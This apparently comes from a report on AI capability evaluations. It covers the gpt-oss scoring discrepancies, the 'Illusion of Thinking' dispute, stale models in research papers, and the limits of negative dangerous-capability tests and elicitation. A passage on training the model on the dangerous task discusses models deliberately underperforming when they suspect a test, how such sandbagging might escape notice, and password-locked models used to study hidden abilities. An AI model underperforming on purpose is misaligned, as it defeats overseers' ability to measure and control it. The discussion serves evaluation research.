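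Many customers used these models through hosting companies. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b with high reasoning on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times for each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts reached 93.3%, while Amazon reached 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

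A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium. This closely fits OpenAI's published scores of 80.0% for medium reasoning without tools and 92.5% for high. After the fix, which gave the model only the setting the tester had asked for, Azure scored 93.3%.

The other low scores had different or unknown causes. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, so its score probably came from an altered model. Amazon's low score had no public explanation, and it was 80.0% when Willison updated the list on 20 August.

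The message format and tools mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the benchmark's public leaderboard showed 26%. Mavrin (2026) read the leaderboard's logs for *In harmony with gpt-oss* and found that the model had tried 860 times to use an editing tool called apply_patch, which the testers had not provided. OpenAI had trained the model to edit files with apply_patch, even though the calls looked like attempts to use an invented tool.

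OpenAI had not published the full set of tools behind its scores, so Mavrin worked out what they were. He gave gpt-oss-20b requests with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to call. He then supplied those tools, along with software that used Harmony directly instead of converting messages to the more common chat format. The results for gpt-oss-20b nearly matched OpenAI's:

| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin |
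|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The tools let the model list, search, open and edit files, and contain no information about the solutions. With high reasoning, Mavrin restarted any run that overflowed the model's memory until it produced a final answer, which may have given the model an advantage. He didn't test the tools and the format separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

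Mavrin also blamed the testing software for the larger model's 36-point gap, although he had rerun only the smaller model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 64.6% over five runs in the paper's own agent software, slightly above OpenAI's figure. The 26% score was therefore far below what the model could do, though it may still have been a fair guide for customers whose own software lacked the right tools.

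In a more general outside test, the larger gpt-oss model scored lower than the smaller one, probably also because of the test's settings. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, reported MMLU scores of 69% for gpt-oss-20b and 66% for gpt-oss-120b, and suggested that the larger model's design was inefficient. OpenAI had measured 80.4% and 85.9% even with low reasoning. The scores Bi and colleagues reported were averages of their own results and published ones. If the published ones were OpenAI's scores for high reasoning, their own runs scored only about 53% and 42%.

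The testers generally capped replies at 2,000 tokens, penalised repeated words and used less random sampling than OpenAI recommends. Any of these settings could have lowered a reasoning model's score. But other reasoning models scored 88% and 90% on MMLU with the same settings, which suggests a problem specific to gpt-oss, perhaps the message format. Nobody seems to have rerun the test to check this.

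Testers can sometimes catch such a fault themselves by looking at partial credit. In *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of geographical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 30% but earned 85% of the partial credit. The researchers attributed the low score to a mismatch between Claude's tool calls and their marking program, and flagged it for checking.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

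In the cases above, a retest showed that the model could do the task. A dispute that began in June 2025 was harder to resolve because the two sides disagreed about what the task was. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on puzzles that they could make larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek's V3.

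On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays this collapse and that both kinds of model have the same "fundamental limitations".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out the answer. Its acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the arguments regardless of who wrote them.

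One argument is that some answers were too long for the models to write. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the models of the time to write in one reply.

Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, the rules make it impossible for six or more pairs to cross in a boat that holds three, so a score of zero there doesn't measure the model's ability. The reply also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one, since the Tower of Hanoi only requires repeating a simple procedure.

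Each of these points has a good answer. The impossible river crossings don't explain why accuracy also fell to zero on the other puzzles. The output limit explains failures only when the solution doesn't fit, and a ten-disk solution needs only about 10,000 tokens, so a failure with ten disks has another cause.

A small, constant error rate could explain the collapse in scores. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 13-disk puzzle almost never, even though it was equally reliable at every move. This supports the view that the larger puzzles mainly measured how accurately a model carries out a long procedure. Such errors are still a limitation for anyone who needs a long, correct answer without checking it.

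The reply also recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves, to separate having a method from carrying it out. This avoids the output limit, but it changes the task far more than an added sentence or a working editing tool does. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may reproduce the program from its training data.

A fairer retest would use only solvable puzzles whose answers fit within the output limit, and report results with and without the ability to run code. The Apple results support the claim that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out very long solutions unaided, but they don't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion or that the limitation was fundamental.

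### How far the research literature lags behind

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how common outdated or poorly described tests are beyond these famous cases. They collected 112,303 records of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to pick out the 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They had the full text of about a quarter of these papers and only the title and abstract of the rest.

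The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. This gap compares different models, unlike an elicitation gap.

The median gap among the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4.1 points per year of publication. Over the same period, the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind.

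The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have been run. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. If the assumed delay between testing and publication is a year, the median falls to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. Researchers who reported dates may be unusually careful, but their papers suggest that the typical researcher was less out of date when testing than the headline figure implies.

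The findings on wording and disclosure don't depend on that guess. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of doing so rose by about 23% a year. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any, while 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

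A study that leaves out its settings may still have used good ones. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, and they acknowledge that results from older models can still be correct. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. This counts against the idea that old models explain most of the negative findings.

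As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, how and when the researchers used it, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts, number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the model version, the kind of AI the claim is about (such as the best available) and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences.

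The test date is on the full list but isn't one of those three, which is odd because their main result depends so much on missing dates. A separate specification of the checklist makes the date compulsory, and they haven't yet reconciled the two versions.

A checklist also can't reveal a fault the tester doesn't know about. Someone who used gpt-oss-120b through Azure in its first days would have reported high reasoning in good faith. But if they had named the host and date, as the full checklist requires, a later reader could have connected the low score to the fault.

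### Why old results last

Models keep improving while papers await publication. If a team tested the best available model and published a year later, its paper would be 12.5 index points behind when it appeared, at the recent rate of progress. Readers who cited it two years after that would be relying on a result 37.5 points out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor could not determine how much of the gap they measured came from such delays.

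Many readers see only the abstract, which rarely mentions the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Doctors and officials then repeat the claim without the details that limited it. The researchers did not trace any real chain of citations, so how often this happens is unknown.

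Repeating a study costs money, especially with the newest models, and a medical study may also need experts to mark the answers again. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research grants should pay for access to models, but they did not test whether cost explains which models researchers choose.

Corrections came quickly where someone could easily rerun the test. Artificial Analysis had new results for Azure within days, and Hugging Face could rerun every model on its leaderboard with the revised program. OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools were harder to reproduce because OpenAI had not disclosed the tools. As of March 2026, seven months after the model's release, Mavrin knew of no earlier independent reproduction. Most academic papers would also be hard to repeat because they don't disclose all their settings. Of the 3,052 full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could check for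 every relevant setting, only 36 disclosed them all.

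## What a negative result in a dangerous-capability test can show

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards can point to a dangerous-capability test that the model failed. The safety argument runs as follows:

1. The test tasks stand in for the harm, so a model that can't do them couldn't help much with the real thing.
2. The model scored below the capability threshold.
3. The testers drew out at least as much ability as any likely misuser will while the model is available.
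4. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous ability.

At most, the premises show that likely misusers can't get the ability out of the model, which is a narrower conclusion than the one in the last line. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this is enough for misuse, because an ability that no attacker can bring out does no harm. It is not enough if the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found.

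The premise about tasks can fail even when the testing is perfect. Nobody can safely try out a biological attack, so testers build an easier or partial version and extrapolate from it. A model that gets 60% of a question set right will probably get about 60% of further questions from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that real attacks aren't drawn from that set. They also worry that a model that barely fails each part of a dangerous task could learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. A test can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on Meta's toy programs didn't mean that it could break into real software.

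To show that a model scores below a danger threshold, a developer has to state the threshold as a number and run the test enough times. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, 14 failures in a row are good evidence, since a model at the threshold would fail all 14 only 4% of the time. With a 1% threshold, similarly strong evidence takes about 300 failures in a row. Many companies have not set a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

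### Why the premise about effort carries the weight

A developer can improve its tasks by hiring specialists and its sample by paying for more runs. Neither shows that its testers tried as hard to draw out the capability as outside users might, because every run under a bad setup has the same fault. The developer has also never met those users, who may rely on methods they have not invented yet.

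Each kind of testing error described so far is a way for it to be false. In these four cases, the model stayed the same and someone changed the test:

| Fault in the first test | Model and tasks | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | GPT-3, general knowledge (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 41.5% |
| Unsuitable answer format | Phi-4, seven benchmarks | 0.7% | over 75% |
| No tools or written reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo, overflow tests, one attempt | 2% | 71% |
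| Only one attempt instead of ten | GPT-4o, beginner hacking exercises | 31% | 51% |

If each of these had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 40%, all four models would have passed as safe at first and crossed the threshold later. These are some of the largest changes on record, and scores on some other tests, such as HealthBench, hardly changed. But a developer that sees only its own low score can't tell whether that score would later rise sharply or stay about the same.

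To support the premise about effort, the developer needs testers who can stand in for the misusers. Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers advanced AI models, has figures that show what such a comparison might involve. Its rules on protecting models from theft describe a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months and spend up to €1 million on one operation. If a group like that worked for four months to get a model to help with an attack, it would put in about 800 working days in total. The same code suggests that testers should usually have at least 20 business days, and a developer would need forty testers to match the group's hours in that time.

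That overstates the number, because attackers also have to plan and carry out the attack. Testers usually have advantages too, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Still, few published test reports include even a rough comparison like this.

### Leaving a margin below the threshold

The simplest reply is to require a score well below the threshold. With a threshold of 40% and a margin of 20 points, only a model that scored under 20% would pass. This rule would have stopped GPT-4o, at 31%, but let through the other three models in the table. A margin protects against a test that was slightly too weak, but not against a broken test, which may produce a score close to zero and so pass the model.

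A developer could set the margin by recording how much its older models' scores rose after release. If 19 of 20 rose by less than 15 points, a margin of 15 would have been enough 95% of the time. This assumes the next model will behave like the earlier ones. The British AI Security Institute's longer hacking tests suggest otherwise, since newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

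METR proposed a more careful approach in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, which base the correction on individual failures. Testers first give the model some basic fine-tuning and the best agent software they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line, read the output and manage tasks too long for its memory. The testers then improve this setup on a set of practice tasks and run the final test on separate ones. They sort the failures into three groups:

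- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, badly formatted commands, software crashes and agents that give up with most of their budget left. The testers must repair these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The testers try to overcome them on the practice tasks, but those that remain in the final test count as failures.
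- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. An agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The testers can either repair these like spurious failures or do their best on the practice tasks and accept what is left.

Suppose a model succeeds in 15 of 100 runs, fails 35 for reasons unrelated to its ability, and fails 50 because it lacks the ability. Its raw score is 15%. If the testers count the 35 unrelated failures as successes, the score rises to 50%, which is above a 40% threshold that the raw score fell below. Counting them all as successes is cautious, since some of those runs would have failed later for lack of ability. Rerunning them would be more accurate but take more work.

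Following METR's guidelines would have caught several of the errors described in earlier sections. Meta's hacking test gave the model no tools and no room to reason, so it would have failed METR's minimum requirements. Phi-4's unreadable JSON was a formatting failure and would count as spurious. So would GPT-5's early stopping on OpenAI's simulated networks, if OpenAI explained it correctly.

The weak point in METR's method is the testers' judgement that a failure has no obvious fix. Careful testers using the method would probably have called GPT-3's chance-level score on the word-in-context test a real failure, but Gwern later reported that better prompts raised the score well above chance.

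METR's guidelines include checks on the testers. If the testers' decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat lower the score, METR treats this as a sign of manipulation. The testers also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR describes its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

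### Training the model on the dangerous task

If prompts fail to bring out an ability, testers can fine-tune the model on the task. Testers rarely know what a model was hiding or failing to show, so it is hard to tell how well fine-tuning works. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using models in which they had deliberately hidden abilities.

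Researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated poor answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They could tell how much each method had missed by comparing its score with the model's score when given the password.

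| Method | What the testers need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on high-quality answers | Often one example for tasks with long answers, a few hundred for the multiple-choice exam MMLU | Recovered nearly all the ability in coding, mathematics and MMLU, but left a large gap in explaining errors in code |
| Training on a weaker model's answers | Answers that are often wrong | Beat the weaker model but often stayed far below the hidden ability, however many examples it had |
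| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers | A way to mark answers, and a model that already gets some right | Recovered most of the ability in coding and explaining errors, but worked less well in mathematics |

Reinforcement learning did worse in mathematics because the model's visible performance was so poor that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. One of the methods generated 640 answers in each round and trained on the best 64. A model that is right 5% of the time would produce about 32 correct answers per round, while one that is right 0.1% of the time would usually produce one or none.

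Training on one group of problems usually unlocked others too, even when each group had its own password. This is encouraging for testers who have good answers for only some parts of a dangerous task. But training on a subject outside the locked group did little to unlock that group. A tester who trained a model only on harmless chemistry and then asked about weapons might therefore miss a hidden ability.

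*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, tested a lock that is harder to break. The lock used circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts on a protected task. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the ability from both the new models and ordinary password-locked ones, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the new models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, and found signs that combining methods works better than using one.

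### How far hidden abilities resemble missed ones

In some ordinary cases, the right words bring out an ability much as a password would, although nobody has set one. The words that Anthropic put at the start of Claude 2.1's reply had this effect. Ordinary cases should be easier than the experiments in one respect, because many different prompts may work and a tester needs to find only one.

In other respects, hidden abilities in real models may be harder to bring out than those Greenblatt and colleagues studied. They trained their models to be good at the hidden task before locking it, which made the ability easier to recover. An ability that a model picked up by accident may be weaker and depend on the context in more complicated ways. The locks were also added late in training. When the researchers trained a toy model with the lock from the beginning, they needed two to four times as many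 examples to undo it, though still not many. They did not study a company that was actively trying to defeat fine-tuning.

The more serious limitation is that fine-tuning addresses only some of the errors in the table of four cases. It can teach a model the expected answer format, stop it from refusing and take the place of solved examples in the prompt. It can't show what the model would do with a debugger or a token budget 20 times larger. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for tools and agent software. Testers therefore need to fine-tune the model and then run it with good tools, good agent software and plenty of tokens.

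Fine-tuning also needs good example answers or a reliable way to grade the model's answers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning will fail for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody can write the training examples. Grading is already hard for some dangerous tasks. Checking a new laboratory procedure takes real experiments, which may themselves be dangerous, whereas a program can check in seconds whether an attack on software worked.

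A negative result may also mean that the model suspected a test and underperformed on purpose. The European Commission's code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception. Redwood Research argues that such a model faces a dilemma. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, the results may look odd next to its other scores and those of earlier models. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit. But testers would not notice a poor result on a few tasks if they had no idea how well the model should do on them. Fine-tuning may not solve the problem either, because a model that recognises its own writing could copy human examples well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

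### Projecting from a capability curve

A developer that can't match a rich attacker's budget can measure the model's performance at several smaller budgets and extrapolate to the larger one. This is the best way to deal with a limited budget, though it carries the risks of extrapolation described earlier. It doesn't correct the other errors. A curve measured with a poor scaffold predicts only how the model would perform with more tokens in that scaffold, and XBOW's results with GPT-5 suggest that a specialised scaffold may bring out abilities that a general one does not.

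Predicting future improvements in method is much harder. Some improvements made after training have raised performance a great deal, as when OpenAI had a second model choose among many solutions to mathematics problems. Barnett and Thiergart cite other cases in which such improvements made a model perform as well as much bigger ones, and they note that scores on many benchmarks rise steadily even when the underlying model stays the same.

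If a model scores 20%, the threshold is 40% and new methods raise its score by 10 points a year, the developer has two years before the result stops being reassuring. But the gains can come suddenly, as they did when Palisade spent a few weeks improving GPT-4o's scaffold.

Some developers test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, they treat that model and slightly stronger ones as safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that a model gains both between one test and the next, or a single change may produce both at once. A better scaffold could easily be such a change, because the same tools may help with both tasks.

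### Retesting after release, and open weights

A developer doesn't have to predict every new method if it can retest when one appears. Redwood Research suggests dividing a model's life into short periods in which the available methods are roughly constant, and testing again in each period. Testers can read the same published research as attackers, so they should be able to keep up with lone attackers who rely on it, but they may not keep up with a well-funded group that develops its own methods in secret.

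If a developer tests a model every six months, a method published the day after one test could go unexamined for almost half a year. That may be acceptable if the developer can respond quickly. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access, add monitoring or withdraw the model.

None of this works once a developer publishes the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. People can copy the files, remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning and keep using the model indefinitely. The premise about effort then has to cover everything anyone will ever do with the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble testers who represent the whole machine-learning research community. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers with the weights are in nearly the same position as the testers, since they too can fine-tune the model and try as many prompts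 as they want. A later test may show that the first was wrong, but the developer can no longer do anything about it.

Supporters of open weights can reply that outsiders find testing errors faster when they can run a model themselves. Mavrin's work on gpt-oss is a good example. Supporters can also point out that open models soon fall behind, so an old one may add nothing to what attackers can already get. The second point is stronger, but it holds only if attackers can already get a better model, so it doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level.

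A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model through its own servers first and publishing the weights months later. The code of practice lists this kind of staged access among its examples of safeguards. It gives users time to discover better methods while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. It doesn't protect against methods that people discover after the weights are published.

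Closed models carry some of the same risk, because someone may steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that a determined state could do this. The developer would then lose control of the model just as if it had published the weights. A safety argument that relies on retesting, or on testers having access that attackers lack, therefore also relies on the developer's security.

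### Relying on safeguards instead

A developer can argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, instead of claiming that the model lacks the dangerous ability. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its replies, monitoring accounts and limiting access to approved users. OpenAI made this argument about hacking when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol in its High category. If the safeguards are good enough, an underestimate of the model's ability matters much less.

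However, the evidence for safeguards is often another negative result. Testers try to get around the safeguards and fail, which shows only that those testers failed with those methods. The developer again has to argue that the testers tried at least as hard as real attackers will. Stelling and colleagues found that no company's framework contained proof that its safeguards would meet their stated goals. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a refusal.

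Safeguards still have a practical advantage while the model stays on the developer's servers. Monitoring can reveal real attempts at misuse, and a company can block a new trick soon after discovering it. If the company wrongly believes the model lacks an ability, it may get no warning, especially if that belief led it to leave out the monitoring. It is therefore usually safer to assume that a model near the threshold has the ability. Acting on that assumption costs money and inconveniences legitimate users, so a company won't want to do it for every model.

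### What companies report

OpenAI acknowledges in its recent system cards that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, but it also uses them to argue that models have not crossed a capability threshold. The two positions are consistent if the company explains why its testing was strong enough to support that conclusion. Critics complained in 2025 that leading developers mostly didn't explain this.

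Part of the complaint was that readers couldn't tell which scores would count as dangerous. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the threshold and did not explain which results would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but OpenAI maintained that its models did not do well enough on such exercises.

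The critics also found signs of weak elicitation. On some tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, Anthropic measured 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

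The critics picked these examples because they looked bad, so they aren't evidence of how often companies fail to draw out a model's full abilities, but they show how little an outsider can learn from a single published score. DeepMind's correction was the clearest response from any of the companies because it produced a figure closer to what a persistent user could achieve. Whether a test should allow several attempts depends on whether the user can recognise the best one.

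By November 2025, reporting differed widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists the methods that eight developers described for their latest models:

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after studying failures, a version without refusals |
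| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompting, a version without refusals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests, prompting |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None |

An empty entry means that the company didn't mention any methods, but it may still have used some. Even the fuller reports omit details. OpenAI, for example, didn't specify which tests used a scaffold or a version of the model without refusals, so readers couldn't tell which negative results deserved more trust.

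### What frameworks and the EU code require

The company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 were similarly uneven. Three of the criteria bear directly on the premise about effort:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Committing to regular tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
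| Accounting for improvements made after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |

Anthropic specified both a time interval and an amount of added computation that would trigger a new test. Naver, a South Korean company, committed to testing every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft committed to retesting at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Hardly any company planned to track changes outside its own models, such as the falling cost of elicitation for attackers, and ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

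These grades involve some judgement, and they measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The commitments can still have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A likely side effect is that a company takes less legal risk by promising to test "as appropriate" than by promising to use a particular method every three months.

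The European code is much more specific. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would mean about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which the code defines as going beyond current best practice. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the tools and software that the model is likely to have in normal use. This minimum is very close to the premise about effort. However, each company decides who the relevant misusers are, so a company that considers only amateurs has an easier standard to meet.

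The code also requires a safety margin for under-elicitation, without specifying a size. Test teams must have enough time and computation, and enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. METR (2025) has written an example framework for a hypothetical developer that follows these rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same rules, includes the reporting requirements. A company must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would almost certainly have exposed Phi-4's problem, since 97% of its JSON replies were unreadable. But if a fault affects only one run in ten, five samples will miss it 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, though the public may see only a summary.

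The company has to update its report when it has good reason to think that its safety argument no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more computation for each task or better test methods. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A model whose files have not changed might seem to qualify for this exception even if attackers have learned to get much more out of it. The company would then have to notice the new methods itself and recognise that they undermine its earlier result.

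## Who should run dangerous-capability tests

The European code also requires a company to notice when its own earlier test of a model was too weak, even though the company wants to keep selling that model. Having someone else run the tests would reduce this conflict of interest, but outside testers can make mistakes too. Outsiders greatly underestimated gpt-oss-120b, apparently because their software lacked the tools the model had learned to use.

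### What the job requires

Testers should have at least as much access to a model as the people whose use they are simulating, and preferably more. If testers can't get dangerous help from a model even when they can fine-tune it and use a version that doesn't refuse, ordinary users are unlikely to do better. Testers who have only the public version may fail just because it refuses to help.

Testers also need the version that customers will get. AISI's first comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used an early checkpoint, so its results didn't reflect how good the later version was. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which guards against this problem.

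The gpt-oss tests showed that testers can have access to a model without knowing it well. Testers also need to understand the harm they are testing for, since a hacking specialist can't judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. They need money for long runs and time to repair faulty setups. Before a release, some outside testers get no time, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days.

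Testers who work differently from the developer may find what it missed, and those with no stake in the answer have less reason to stop at a convenient result. Typical positions in late 2026 look roughly like this, though individual testers differ:

| Tester | Access | Knowledge of the model | Expertise in the harm | Money for long runs | Variety of methods | Time before release | Stake in the answer |
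|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Highest | Can hire it | Ample | Low | Months | Gains from a low score |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Some, with the developer's help | High in its own field | Often depends on the developer | Moderate | None to several weeks | Wants to be invited back |
| Government institute | Often unreleased models | Some | Highest on secret subjects | Good | Moderate | Days to weeks | National interests |
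| Rival company | Public version | Little | Good, especially in hacking | Ample | Moderate | None | Gains from a high score |
| Security vendor | Public version, sometimes more under contract | Little | High in hacking only | Moderate | Moderate | Usually none | Gains from publicity |
| Academics | Public version | Little | Varies by field | Little | High across many groups | None | Gain from a publishable result |
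| Open contest | Public version | Little | Varies by entrant | Prizes only | Highest | None | Entrants gain from a high score |

"Contracted" includes non-profits that work under an agreement without taking a fee. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every tester in the table gets full access, but not the developer's knowledge.

### Developers

Several well-known errors by outside testers, including those with Claude 2.1 and gpt-oss, happened because the testers didn't know something the developer knew. A developer can also start testing during training, fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and run long tests on its own computers.

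Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, accepts that developers have "substantially more context and expertise" for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could build up. This concession is somewhat more credible because Apollo's work depends on companies giving outsiders access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that outside assessments can't replace internal ones.

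However, the developer's interest in a low score can bias the result even if nobody cheats. Engineers who get 15% on a coding benchmark where they expected 60% will look for a bug. If they get 15% on a biological-weapons test where they hoped for a low score, they may accept it. The developer's knowledge of its model helps only if someone is motivated to use it.

Testing by the developer would have prevented the errors with Claude 2.1 and gpt-oss, but a developer that knows its model well can still choose a poor method. Meta had full control of its Llama models when it ran its hacking tests in 2024, yet it allowed every model only one reply and no tools.

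### Outside testers

Google retested Meta's hacking exercises, and Palisade worked with GPT-4o. Both teams brought out abilities that weaker setups had missed, and neither had anything to gain from a low score.

Outsiders who work with several developers can also develop skills that no single developer would pay for. Apollo Research makes this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The argument applies equally to ordinary faults, because an evaluator who has seen one company's agents give up early will know to look for the same fault in another's.

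Outside evaluators also have interests, which can bias their results in either direction. A rival developer or a seller of security products usually gains when a model is rated dangerous, because the rating embarrasses a competitor or advertises a product. Such evaluators may exaggerate the danger, but their interest in finding it makes them a useful check on a developer that gains from a low score. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test again next year has a reason to be lenient, so its reassuring results deserve more scrutiny than its alarming ones.

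Testers' limited knowledge of a model is probably a bigger problem than bias. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, concludes that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. Academics are usually worse off. Stanford HAI, which reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies, points out that a company can restrict the accounts researchers depend on, and that many companies block requests that safety tests often have to make.

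An outsider can easily solve part of this problem by sending the developer the exact prompts, the tools and a few of the model's replies before publishing, and asking what is wrong with the setup. Anthropic fixed the recall test of Claude 2.1 by adding just one sentence to the prompt. The developer can't use its suggestions to hide a dangerous ability as long as the outsider runs both the original and the revised setup and reports the higher score.

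### Governments

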